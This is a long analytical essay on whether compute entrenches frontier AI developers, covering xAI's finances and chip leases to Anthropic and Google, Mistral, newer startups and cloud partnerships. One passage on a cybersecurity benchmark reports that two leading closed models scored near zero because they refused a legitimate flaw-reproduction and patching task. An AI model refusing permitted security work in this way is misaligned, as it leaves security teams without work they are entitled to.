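Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It raised about $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt, and $20 billion in January 2026, for a total of roughly $42 billion.

Much of the money went into the Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, says they took 122 and 91 days to build. Data centres of that size more often take a year or two. SpaceX argued in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that owning its chips let it train models more cheaply and quickly, and that "control of the physical stack" would determine the future of AI.

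Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. If so, Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute as OpenAI's o1 and over a hundred times as much as DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month earlier.

The table compares each model with its rivals. The 2026 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

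| Model | Released | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Well behind GPT-4 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Third place on the LMSYS leaderboard |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First place on the same leaderboard |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | First on a combined index of benchmarks until GPT-5 came out a month later |
| Grok 4.3 | First half of 2026 | 38 points |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 56 points, 6 behind Claude Fable 5 |
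| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 behind Claude Opus 5 |
| Grok 4.8 | Still in beta in December 2026 | Behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Musk |

So money did quickly buy xAI a frontier model. SpaceX claims in its prospectus that Grok reached frontier-level scores on the GPQA science questions sooner after its first release than any other leading developer's models had. This is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had already invented reasoning models, which xAI could copy.

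### The merger and the leases

xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, but the deal gave xAI an owner with a profitable business, the satellite internet service Starlink. In May, before its stock market listing, SpaceX filed a prospectus that let outsiders see for the first time what the AI unit cost.

| Period | AI unit's revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
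|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |

Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. That wouldn't have covered the AI unit's operating loss, let alone its spending on chips and buildings. Most of the AI unit's revenue didn't come from AI. The newsletter fundaai splits its 2025 revenue into $1.84 billion from advertising on X and $1.36 billion from AI services and infrastructure. Anthropic took in about as much in the third quarter of 2025 alone as the unit made from AI all year. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the whole unit's revenue in early 2026 was about a third lower than Twitter's alone in the quarter before Musk bought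 it.

SpaceX also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX said the agreement was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, according to a regulatory filing cited in 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026). ICT Business names the startup Reflection AI as another customer.

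The leases quickly raised the AI unit's revenue. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that compute contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Without them, the unit's revenue would have been about $960 million, not much more than in the first quarter. Gerut (2026) reported that the unit's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than Starlink's, and that SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company, $2.79 billion. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion of that. The rest of SpaceX, which had lost almost $2 billion in the second quarter, earned the remaining $420 million.

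In November, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's payments would grow much larger, to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity due in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. The same report put Google's payments at about $800 million a month, though the filing's figure is still $920 million, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. Anthropic would then pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026.

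Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, reported that SpaceX already makes more than half its money by renting out compute. That was probably not true in the third quarter, because the entire AI unit, including X and Grok, brought in 52% of revenue. It should become true once Anthropic starts paying in full. The two leases would then bring in about $11.7 billion a quarter, compared with $7 billion from Starlink and rockets in the third quarter.

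### Why xAI had chips to spare

A developer that is short of compute doesn't usually rent out a large data centre. SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because xAI couldn't make good use of it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that SpaceX did so after its own teams struggled with the site. The teams ran into delays linking it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Its network equipment was ageing, and it held several generations of Nvidia chips.

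Mixing chips of different speeds wastes computing power in large training runs. The developer divides each step among thousands of chips, which must exchange their results before any of them can start the next step, so the others wait for the slowest. If a tenth of the chips run at half the speed of the rest and each chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips spend half their time waiting, and the cluster does only a little more than half of what it could. Engineers can reduce the waste by giving slower chips less to do, but this takes time and skill. Slow links between sites cause similar waiting.

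Inference requires much less coordination between chips than training does. A small group of chips can answer a user's question without waiting for the rest of the data centre, so Anthropic could use compute that xAI couldn't. The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve Claude's subscribers.

The fault didn't stop xAI from training Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, but it seems to have become a problem when the company wanted to train a larger model across several sites. xAI then moved its training to Colossus 2, which uses a single generation of chips. A company with enough money can fix this kind of problem, though the fix is expensive.

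The loss of staff may have done more damage, since chips are of little use without enough people to plan large training runs. 虎嗅网 reported that eight of xAI's co-founders had left, and that its pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five within a year. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The project to build a coding model had at least four leaders in a few months, and somebody deleted important training data by mistake.

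xAI had also, reportedly, spent months training its coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off its access, engineers carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary until the middle of May 2026, the month in which Anthropic became its tenant. xAI had plenty of chips and distilled anyway, which suggests that it lacked something else, probably people who knew how to train a good coding model.

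But the recovery that summer suggests that the staff losses were not decisive. Grok 4.3 had scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, and by August Grok 4.6 scored 61. Grok 4.6 also came close to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of long office tasks, so tuning for public benchmarks can't explain the whole improvement. It cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5.

Cursor, a popular coding tool, seems to have been part of the reason. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first model that the company trained with Cursor. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. It could apparently buy the skills and data it lacked, but for more than xAI had raised from investors in all its own funding rounds.

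According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the further improvement in August came from a longer supplementary training run, better data and a better training method. The company also used Grok 4.5 to generate examples for its successor. Compute contributes to all of this, so the recovery shows only that chips weren't enough by themselves, not that they were unimportant.

xAI has also struggled to win paying customers. The newsletter writer theinnovationattorney calculated that 6.3 million of the AI unit's monthly users paid for a subscription. That would be about 5% of the roughly 117 million who used Grok's AI features. It is only 1.1% of the unit's 550 million monthly users, but most of those used X without using Grok. Revenue is stronger evidence of the weakness. Google's lease alone, at $11 billion a year for 110,000 chips, brings in eight times as much as all of xAI's AI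 services and infrastructure did in 2025.

### Whether renting simply paid better

On a more flattering account, xAI rented out some of its chips because they were worth more to Anthropic and Google than to itself, not because it had failed, and it kept training Grok with the rest.

SpaceX is clearly not renting out surplus hardware cheaply. Google's fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 chips comes to roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, while Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3 for the older H800. The comparison isn't exact, because newer chips do several times as much work and the fee covers related equipment. At Google's price, a three-month training run on 100,000 chips would cost SpaceX about $2.5 billion in lost rent, roughly five times what OpenAI spent on the final training runs of all the models it released in 2024.

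Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. The research firm PitchBook concluded from this that SpaceX could recover its investment in less than a month. The $2.7 million almost certainly leaves out the chips. The AI unit's capital spending came to more than $20 billion in the fifteen months to March 2026, when it had about a gigawatt of compute, which is closer to $20 million per megawatt. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per megawatt, the payback would take about a year, which would still make the data centre a very good investment if the tenants stay.

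It is unclear whether the company was still competing at the frontier. Musk called the Anthropic lease a short-term arrangement and raised the possibility of taking the compute back, according to 虎嗅网. SpaceX also kept building. Its compute capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier, and *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports plans for another $74 billion of data centres in Texas and Arizona. But SpaceX would need data centres whether it planned to train its own models or rent compute to others, so the construction doesn't show which it intends.

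The evidence from inside the company points more towards renting out compute. The Times's sources said Musk had told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI, and that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores. He briefly renamed an internal chat group to say that the company should sell compute because its products couldn't compete. SpaceX ended an AI tutoring programme in September and disbanded the team behind Grok Imagine's visual tools. But it also moved staff from a project called Digital Optimus to Grok's core functions, which fits a company still trying to win with its main model.

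The leases have also spread beyond the hardware xAI had trouble with. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was expanding into Colossus 2, where xAI trains its own models. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft over the summer, and describes Musk as reluctant at first. Technical trouble at Colossus 1 may explain the first lease but not the later ones.

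### What this means for entrenchment

Compute has been scarce, at least for the industry as a whole. Anthropic wouldn't pay a competitor $3.1 billion a month for something it could easily get elsewhere. xAI, by contrast, had plenty of chips, but in early 2026 it was short of nearly everything else.

If problems with staffing, customers and engineering held xAI back, then owning a lot of compute isn't enough to keep a company at the frontier. The leaders might still have a lasting advantage, but it wouldn't come from compute. If a government gave a startup 200,000 free chips, the startup might rent them to Anthropic instead of using them to compete.

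If xAI rented its chips to Anthropic simply because that paid better than using them, the case for entrenchment is stronger. Anthropic would then have so many paying customers that it could offer more for the chips than xAI could earn with them. Even though xAI owned the chips, they would have gone to a leader that had more profitable uses for them. This resembles Sutton's theory, in which the firms with the most revenue can justify the most spending. An entrant that rents its chips is in a weaker position than xAI, since it has to outbid Anthropic directly.

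The two explanations largely overlap. Renting out chips earns more than Grok mostly because Grok has few paying customers, which is partly because its models have led for so little time. Most likely, weak staffing and technical trouble left chips idle in early 2026, and leasing them out proved very profitable, which gave Musk a good reason to sign more leases even after Grok had recovered.

xAI may never have had enough compute for a fair test. At the end of 2025, it had a little over a third as much as OpenAI. By the earlier formula for a follower's lag, that gap alone would put a developer about five months behind, roughly where many people would have placed Grok for much of its history. However, xAI was not using all the compute it owned, which weakens the argument that it had too little.

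xAI also can't show that compute is necessary. The evidence for that comes mostly from the Chinese developers, whose best models have usually stayed several months behind with far fewer chips. Put together, the two cases support a modest conclusion: nobody has yet stayed at the frontier without a great deal of compute, and having it doesn't keep a developer there.

Azoulay and colleagues expected the owners of scarce assets such as compute to capture much of the profit from AI, and SpaceX is now doing so. But they had the established technology giants in mind. A newcomer built some of the world's most valuable data centres within three years, so the market for supplying compute was easier to enter than they thought. Other newcomers now sell compute as well.

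### What Musk brought, and what would settle the case

Very few founders could repeat what Musk did with xAI. He raised billions of dollars from investors before xAI had much revenue. He controlled X, which gave Grok access to hundreds of millions of people and about 350 million posts a day. He also controlled SpaceX, a rocket company with a profitable internet business, which took on xAI's losses and then set out to raise $75 billion on the stock market. Some SpaceX shares carry ten votes each, so he can keep paying for an unprofitable AI lab even if other shareholders object. Engineers who had written software for Starlink and Starship helped rewrite xAI's training software, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

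Lasting success for xAI would show only that the frontier is open to someone with Musk's resources, which is close to what Korinek and Vipra concluded in 2024. Failure would be more informative, because it would be hard to name an entrant with a better chance of succeeding through capital alone. It would still leave doubt about Musk's management, since a founder who kept more of his researchers might have done better with the same chips.

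The next test is Grok 5. In November 2025 Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. By April the company was training seven models at Colossus II, including one with 10 trillion parameters, but Grok 5 still hadn't appeared in early December. Smaller releases slipped too. Grok 4.7 missed its September date, apparently because its training had penalised long answers so heavily that it stopped too early on difficult tasks, as 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported. On 10 November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was no match for Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

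If Grok 5 comes first on independent tests, including private ones, and its successor is still level with the leaders after their next releases, money can buy a lasting place at the frontier, though at a price almost nobody else could afford. If Grok 5 uses more training compute than its rivals and still trails them, xAI lacked something other than chips. Grok 4 already held first place for a month, so another lead that short would not settle the question.

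The leases provide a second test, which may come sooner. Google can leave with 90 days' notice from 2027, and SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease on the same notice. SpaceX is still trying to lead if it gives up some of that rent to train the model after Grok 5. But if Grok keeps slipping while Anthropic's share of Colossus II grows, xAI will have become a supplier to the companies it set out to beat.

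## Whether independent startups last: Mistral and the well-funded newcomers

xAI ended up with an owner that could pay for its chips. Mistral, which is almost exactly as old, still has none. It has raised about a sixth as much as xAI did, and in September 2026 investors valued it at nearly twice what they had a year before. It has managed this without ever leading the rankings, and a growing part of what it sells isn't a model at all.

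### Mistral's first three years

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. About a month later, before they had a product, they had lined up €105 million from investors. Four larger rounds followed.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor | Best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed | None |
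| December 2023 | €385 million | About $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Mixtral 8x7B, roughly level with GPT-3.5 |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | About €5.8 billion | General Catalyst | Mistral Large |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML | Mistral Medium 3.1 |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung | Mistral Medium 3.5 |

Mistral's five funding rounds total €5.8 billion, or about $6.7 billion at the exchange rate used for the latest round in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026). Everything Mistral has raised would have covered about two months of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Even if only 60% of that compute went to R&D, the money would have covered the R&D share for little more than three months.

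Mistral probably came closest to the frontier in February 2024, when it released Mistral Large. In Mistral's own tests, the model ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available to developers through an API. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that it had cost less than €20 million to train. That month, Microsoft made a small investment in Mistral and began selling the model through its cloud. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 itself had cost only $40 million to train, so a ten-month-old startup could still get that close for less than €20 million.

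The leaders' budgets then grew much faster than Mistral's. Mistral started building its own data centres, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for one south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. It hoped to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, about a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Mistral's current flagship, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Each chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 9,500 H100s, well under 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

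Mistral hasn't published the length of the run. If all 3,800 chips ran for three months at 30% utilisation, they performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be about twice the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which was already more than a year old.

### How far behind Large 4 is

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026 and called it the best open-weight model for coding. Its main evidence included results on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. The table combines Mistral's figures with those in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

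| Model | Developer | Weights | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, "1017" version | DeepSeek | Open | 28.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Open, after a short delay | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 17.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | 17.3% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Open | 7.6% |
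| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | Open | 2.9% |

Mistral's claim to first place depended on a score of 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which apparently came from an earlier version of that model. The updated version, dated 17 October as its name suggests, scored much higher. A week after Mistral's release, Thinking Machines also passed Mistral's model with one that uses about a third as many active parameters.

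The gap with the closed models matters more here. Fable 5.2 scored two and a half times as high as Large 4. In blind comparisons that Mistral itself published, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78%. Large 4 solved an average of 50 of the 69 chip-programming tasks that Thinking Machines ran, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These results put Mistral alongside the better Chinese developers, in the crowded group behind the frontier that Vipra and Korinek predicted.

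That is a respectable place for a company with so little compute. It supports Goldstein and Salib's case that following the leaders is cheap, but not the claim that Mistral is still competing for first place.

### Selling control

Mistral has partly stopped claiming to be a frontier developer. Its funding announcement said AI's "first wave" was about which model was the most powerful. Mistral AI says organisations and governments now want to use AI without giving up control over their data and infrastructure, and it offers them open-weight models, the data centres to run them in and the software around them. Its website now describes it as "#1 in Sovereign AI". But Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, hasn't given up on better models, and said the new money was for training "bigger and faster models", as Kobie reported in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*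 (2026).

Some customers would rather have control over their model than use one that is a few months more advanced. In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. The preview version of Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. A bank's security team that needs this work will choose the model that does it, wherever it ranks overall. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described Mistral's pitch as aimed at businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its supplier, or its supplier's government, later decides.

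But openness gives Mistral an advantage only over the closed developers. A European bank can also download GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's models and run them on its own servers. On a broader cybersecurity index in Mistral's own announcement, models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi scored 57% and 56%, compared with 51% for Large 4. Mistral's advantage over these Chinese developers is that it is European, which matters a lot to an army or a ministry and probably less to a shipping company. That advantage is even weaker against the American startups Thinking Machines and Reflection, which also sell open models that customers can adapt, unless customers distrust America as well as China.

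Mistral's business is real but small. In April it forecast that its revenue would reach $80 million a month by the end of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about 70 times that. Mistral names more than 125 large companies as customers. If they provided most of the $80 million, they would each pay an average of several million dollars a year, which would make Mistral look more like a consultancy or cloud provider than a popular chatbot business.

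*Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that manufacturers led Mistral's last two funding rounds. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the September round. The European Commission set up this fund of about €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Public money with a political purpose makes Mistral's survival harder to interpret. If Europe will pay to have an AI developer of its own, Mistral can survive even if high barriers keep it from the frontier.

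Mistral therefore passes half of the third test. It has lasted as an independent company, but mostly by finding customers whose main concern isn't using a frontier model.

### Billions before a product

Mistral had no product when it raised its first €105 million, a startling sum at the time. Several later startups raised ten times as much or more at the same stage.

| Developer | Money raised | Compute | Models released | Latest reported position |
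|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion, then a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Google chips, now Nvidia systems | None by late August 2026 | Possibly close to a first product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in its first round, then an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Nvidia systems | Four since July 2026 | Preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion |
| Reflection AI | About $2 billion in October 2025 | Reportedly rents from SpaceX | Beam, in October 2026 | Competing with Chinese open models on cost |

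Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of investors backing a person, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has no revenue and no plan to sell products soon, and LinkedIn listed only 33 employees, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Sutskever helped show in 2012 that neural networks improve with more data and computing power, but he now doubts that scale alone will produce the next breakthrough. He says the company works on neglected aspects of how the human brain functions. If he is right, a small team with a better idea could overtake the leaders without matching their spending, which would undermine the argument that computing costs entrench them.

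Yet Safe Superintelligence has sought more compute, and it expects its Nvidia deal to provide a tenfold increase within twelve months, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). 卜 reported that Nvidia invested after a rare look at the company's secret research. That gave Nvidia better evidence than most investors have had, but it also gains from having a famous customer, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm.

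Thinking Machines has a record that outsiders can check. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and the company trained it on about 45 trillion tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). By the usual formula, that is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than V4-Pro. At the price and utilisation assumed for V4-Pro, the run would have cost about $25 million, little more than 1% of the startup's first funding round. (It used newer chips, so this is only a rough guide.)

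*Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling wasn't the best model available and offered it as something for businesses to adapt. 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, relays a Financial Times report that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek's V3 and that its later training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, Inkling may have indirectly picked up some of Claude's habits. A team led by OpenAI's former technology chief, with $2 billion to spend, chose to start from work that Chinese followers had already published.

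The company has progressed quickly since then. Inkling 2 Small followed in November, and two weeks later the company released a version small enough to run on a laptop. It has had more trouble keeping staff. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of them have left, some for Meta.

Startups can clearly raise the money to train one model, but continuing to compete takes more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the proposed round at $5 billion to $6 billion, with $2.5 billion to $3 billion from Nvidia. The entire round would pay for less than a sixth of a data centre big enough for the gigawatt of Nvidia systems in the startup's March deal. Somebody else will have to own the data centre, and the startup will have to convince that owner it can pay the rent for years.

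Reflection is further back. On 16 October it released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that, by Reflection's own figures, trailed the top Chinese models on a standard test of command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam uses fewer tokens to finish a job, and Reflection hopes customers will care more about the cost of each finished job than about test scores. When it announced Beam, Reflection compared it with GLM-5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*), which was already several months old.

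Two of the largest first funding rounds of 2026 went to researchers who want to avoid competing on language models. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver of DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in April for systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Nvidia invested in both. Like Safe Superintelligence, both companies are betting that a different method will work, so they provide little evidence about the cost of catching up by the usual method.

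### Challengers that gave up the race

Three startups founded before 2023 show what can happen when a company has to pay its next computing bill. One of them, Inflection, did not release its first competitive model until after 2023 had begun.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. The planned cluster was about a fifth the size of what OpenAI had at the end of the year, a better ratio than almost any entrant has today. In March 2024, Inflection released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Within two weeks, Microsoft hired its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models.

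Amazon did something similar that June with Adept, which had raised about $415 million to build software agents. In August Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that included a licence to the company's technology. Each startup carried on without the people who had made it a contender. The buyers avoided formal acquisitions, but Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection amounted to a merger, and then cleared it.

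The startups gave the cost of models as a reason. Adept said in its announcement that its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its models instead of building its product. Dominic Perella, who took over at Character.AI, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", too much for even a very large startup budget. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, said his company was no longer trying to build the next generation of models. Suleyman, by then running Microsoft's AI division, estimated in late 2025 that keeping up would cost hundreds of billions of dollars over the next five to ten years.

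These people had seen the accounts, so their explanation deserves weight. It is also the most flattering one available, because blaming expensive compute sounds better than admitting that too few people paid for the product. Both can be true of the same company. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users in early 2024 and hardly any revenue.

Comparison with Anthropic suggests that Inflection's explanation is incomplete. In a single 2023 funding round, Inflection raised three times what Anthropic spent on compute that year, so it could have matched that spending. But it couldn't show investors how it would pay for compute in 2024 and 2025. The danger was the rising cost of compute, which a company with growing sales had a way to pay.

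### How Anthropic got in

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI in 2021. Two years later, they wanted Anthropic to be among the leading developers and told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023.

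Google had already invested about $300 million in Anthropic and become its main cloud provider when Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. Google committed up to another $2 billion a month later. Anthropic in turn made Amazon a major supplier and agreed to use Amazon-designed chips. In March 2024, Amazon completed its $4 billion investment and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which soon passed GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. Anthropic had taken about three years to reach that point, and Amazon's investment alone was nine times Anthropic's compute bill for 2023.

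So partnerships with cloud companies got a startup, Anthropic, to the frontier, and it has stayed there for more than two and a half years. Neither partner controls it. Britain's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that Google hadn't gained material influence over the company. In early 2025 Google's stake was about 14%, with no votes or board seat, according to court documents that the New York Times obtained. By then Anthropic was selling enough to look for more suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia joined as investors in November 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX as well.

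Some of the conditions that helped Anthropic no longer hold for a startup founded today. In 2023 training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, so a follower with a few hundred million could afford several attempts. Amazon also urgently needed a partner like Anthropic, because Microsoft had OpenAI, Google had its own researchers, and Amazon had no model that could compete with either. Amazon now has Anthropic, and newer startups have received their backing mostly from Nvidia.

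Nvidia's motive may be similar. Google and Amazon both design chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Nvidia loses a customer whenever a developer trains on those chips instead. 卜 interprets the investments in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines as an effort to ensure that well-known developers choose Nvidia first. Safe Superintelligence's move away from Google's chips is consistent with that interpretation. Rivalry between suppliers helps startups that can't cover their own costs, but only as long as the suppliers think winning these customers is worth the subsidy.

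### A way in or a form of dependence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents about the three largest partnerships (Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic). Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, appeared in January 2025, in Khan's last days as chair. By then the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic.

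The staff found that the cloud companies had received more than ordinary shareholders do. The contracts gave them rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the partner's cloud services. The partners also shared technology and confidential information, and developers received discounted computing. The report said the partnerships might harm competition by making it harder for other startups to get chips and engineers, making it costly for developers to change suppliers, and giving cloud companies sensitive information about firms whose models compete with their own. It did not find that the partnerships had broken the law.

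The spending requirement can reduce what an investment costs the cloud company. Suppose a cloud company puts $1 billion into a startup, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $600 million to provide. The cloud company has paid a net $600 million for a $1 billion stake, and it can report $1 billion in sales. It saves this money only if it had computing to spare. If another customer would have paid full price for the same chips, the stake cost $1 billion. In a shortage, then, the cloud company gets less of a discount than it appears to, and the startup gets computing that other customers were waiting for.

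Depending on a partner is riskiest for a startup with one supplier, little revenue and no other use for its staff. The partner is often the first outsider to know that the startup is running out of money, and is usually the most likely buyer. Microsoft, for example, invested in Inflection and later hired its staff.

A successful developer can renegotiate with its cloud provider. OpenAI once had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and in October it gave that up too, in a deal that committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of its services. Anthropic's long list of suppliers also suggests that strong sales can turn a partnership into an ordinary purchase. But both developers took their partners' money before they gained this bargaining power, and most of the startups that hope to follow them are still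 at the first stage.

So far, partnerships seem to have helped the few companies that found paying customers before they could no longer afford compute to reach the frontier. The rest still seem to be waiting to get there. This judgement rests on two successes, both of which began before 2023. It doesn't yet include any startup that entered later, got its chips through a partner, reached the frontier and then diversified.

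A developer's contracts would partly show how independent it is, especially any exclusivity clauses, vetoes over a sale and penalties for moving work to another cloud. The prices it pays for computing would show more. If Safe Superintelligence pays Nvidia and its cloud providers what an unconnected customer pays, its investor has gained little beyond a stake. If it pays far less, losing the investor could end its research. Another measure is the share of a developer's compute that comes from its largest partner, and Anthropic's share should keep falling each year if the company is really independent.

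Google sells chips to Anthropic and trains Gemini on the same kind. When it can't supply both, it has to decide whose training run to delay. Outsiders would learn a good deal from knowing how often it has delayed Anthropic's, but that evidence would be the hardest to get.

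## How the concentration of compute has moved

Concentration of compute ownership can change separately from concentration of compute use. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to more than a million H100-equivalents but owned almost none of them. Google owned about five million and rented out many of them, including some to Anthropic. When SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, the use of about 280,000 H100-equivalents moved from one developer to another, but SpaceX still owned them.

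Compute owners matter because they choose who can rent it, which is the power Corrigan warned about, and users matter because they train the models. Almost all public figures on either group come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods would distort nearly all accounts of the trend.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

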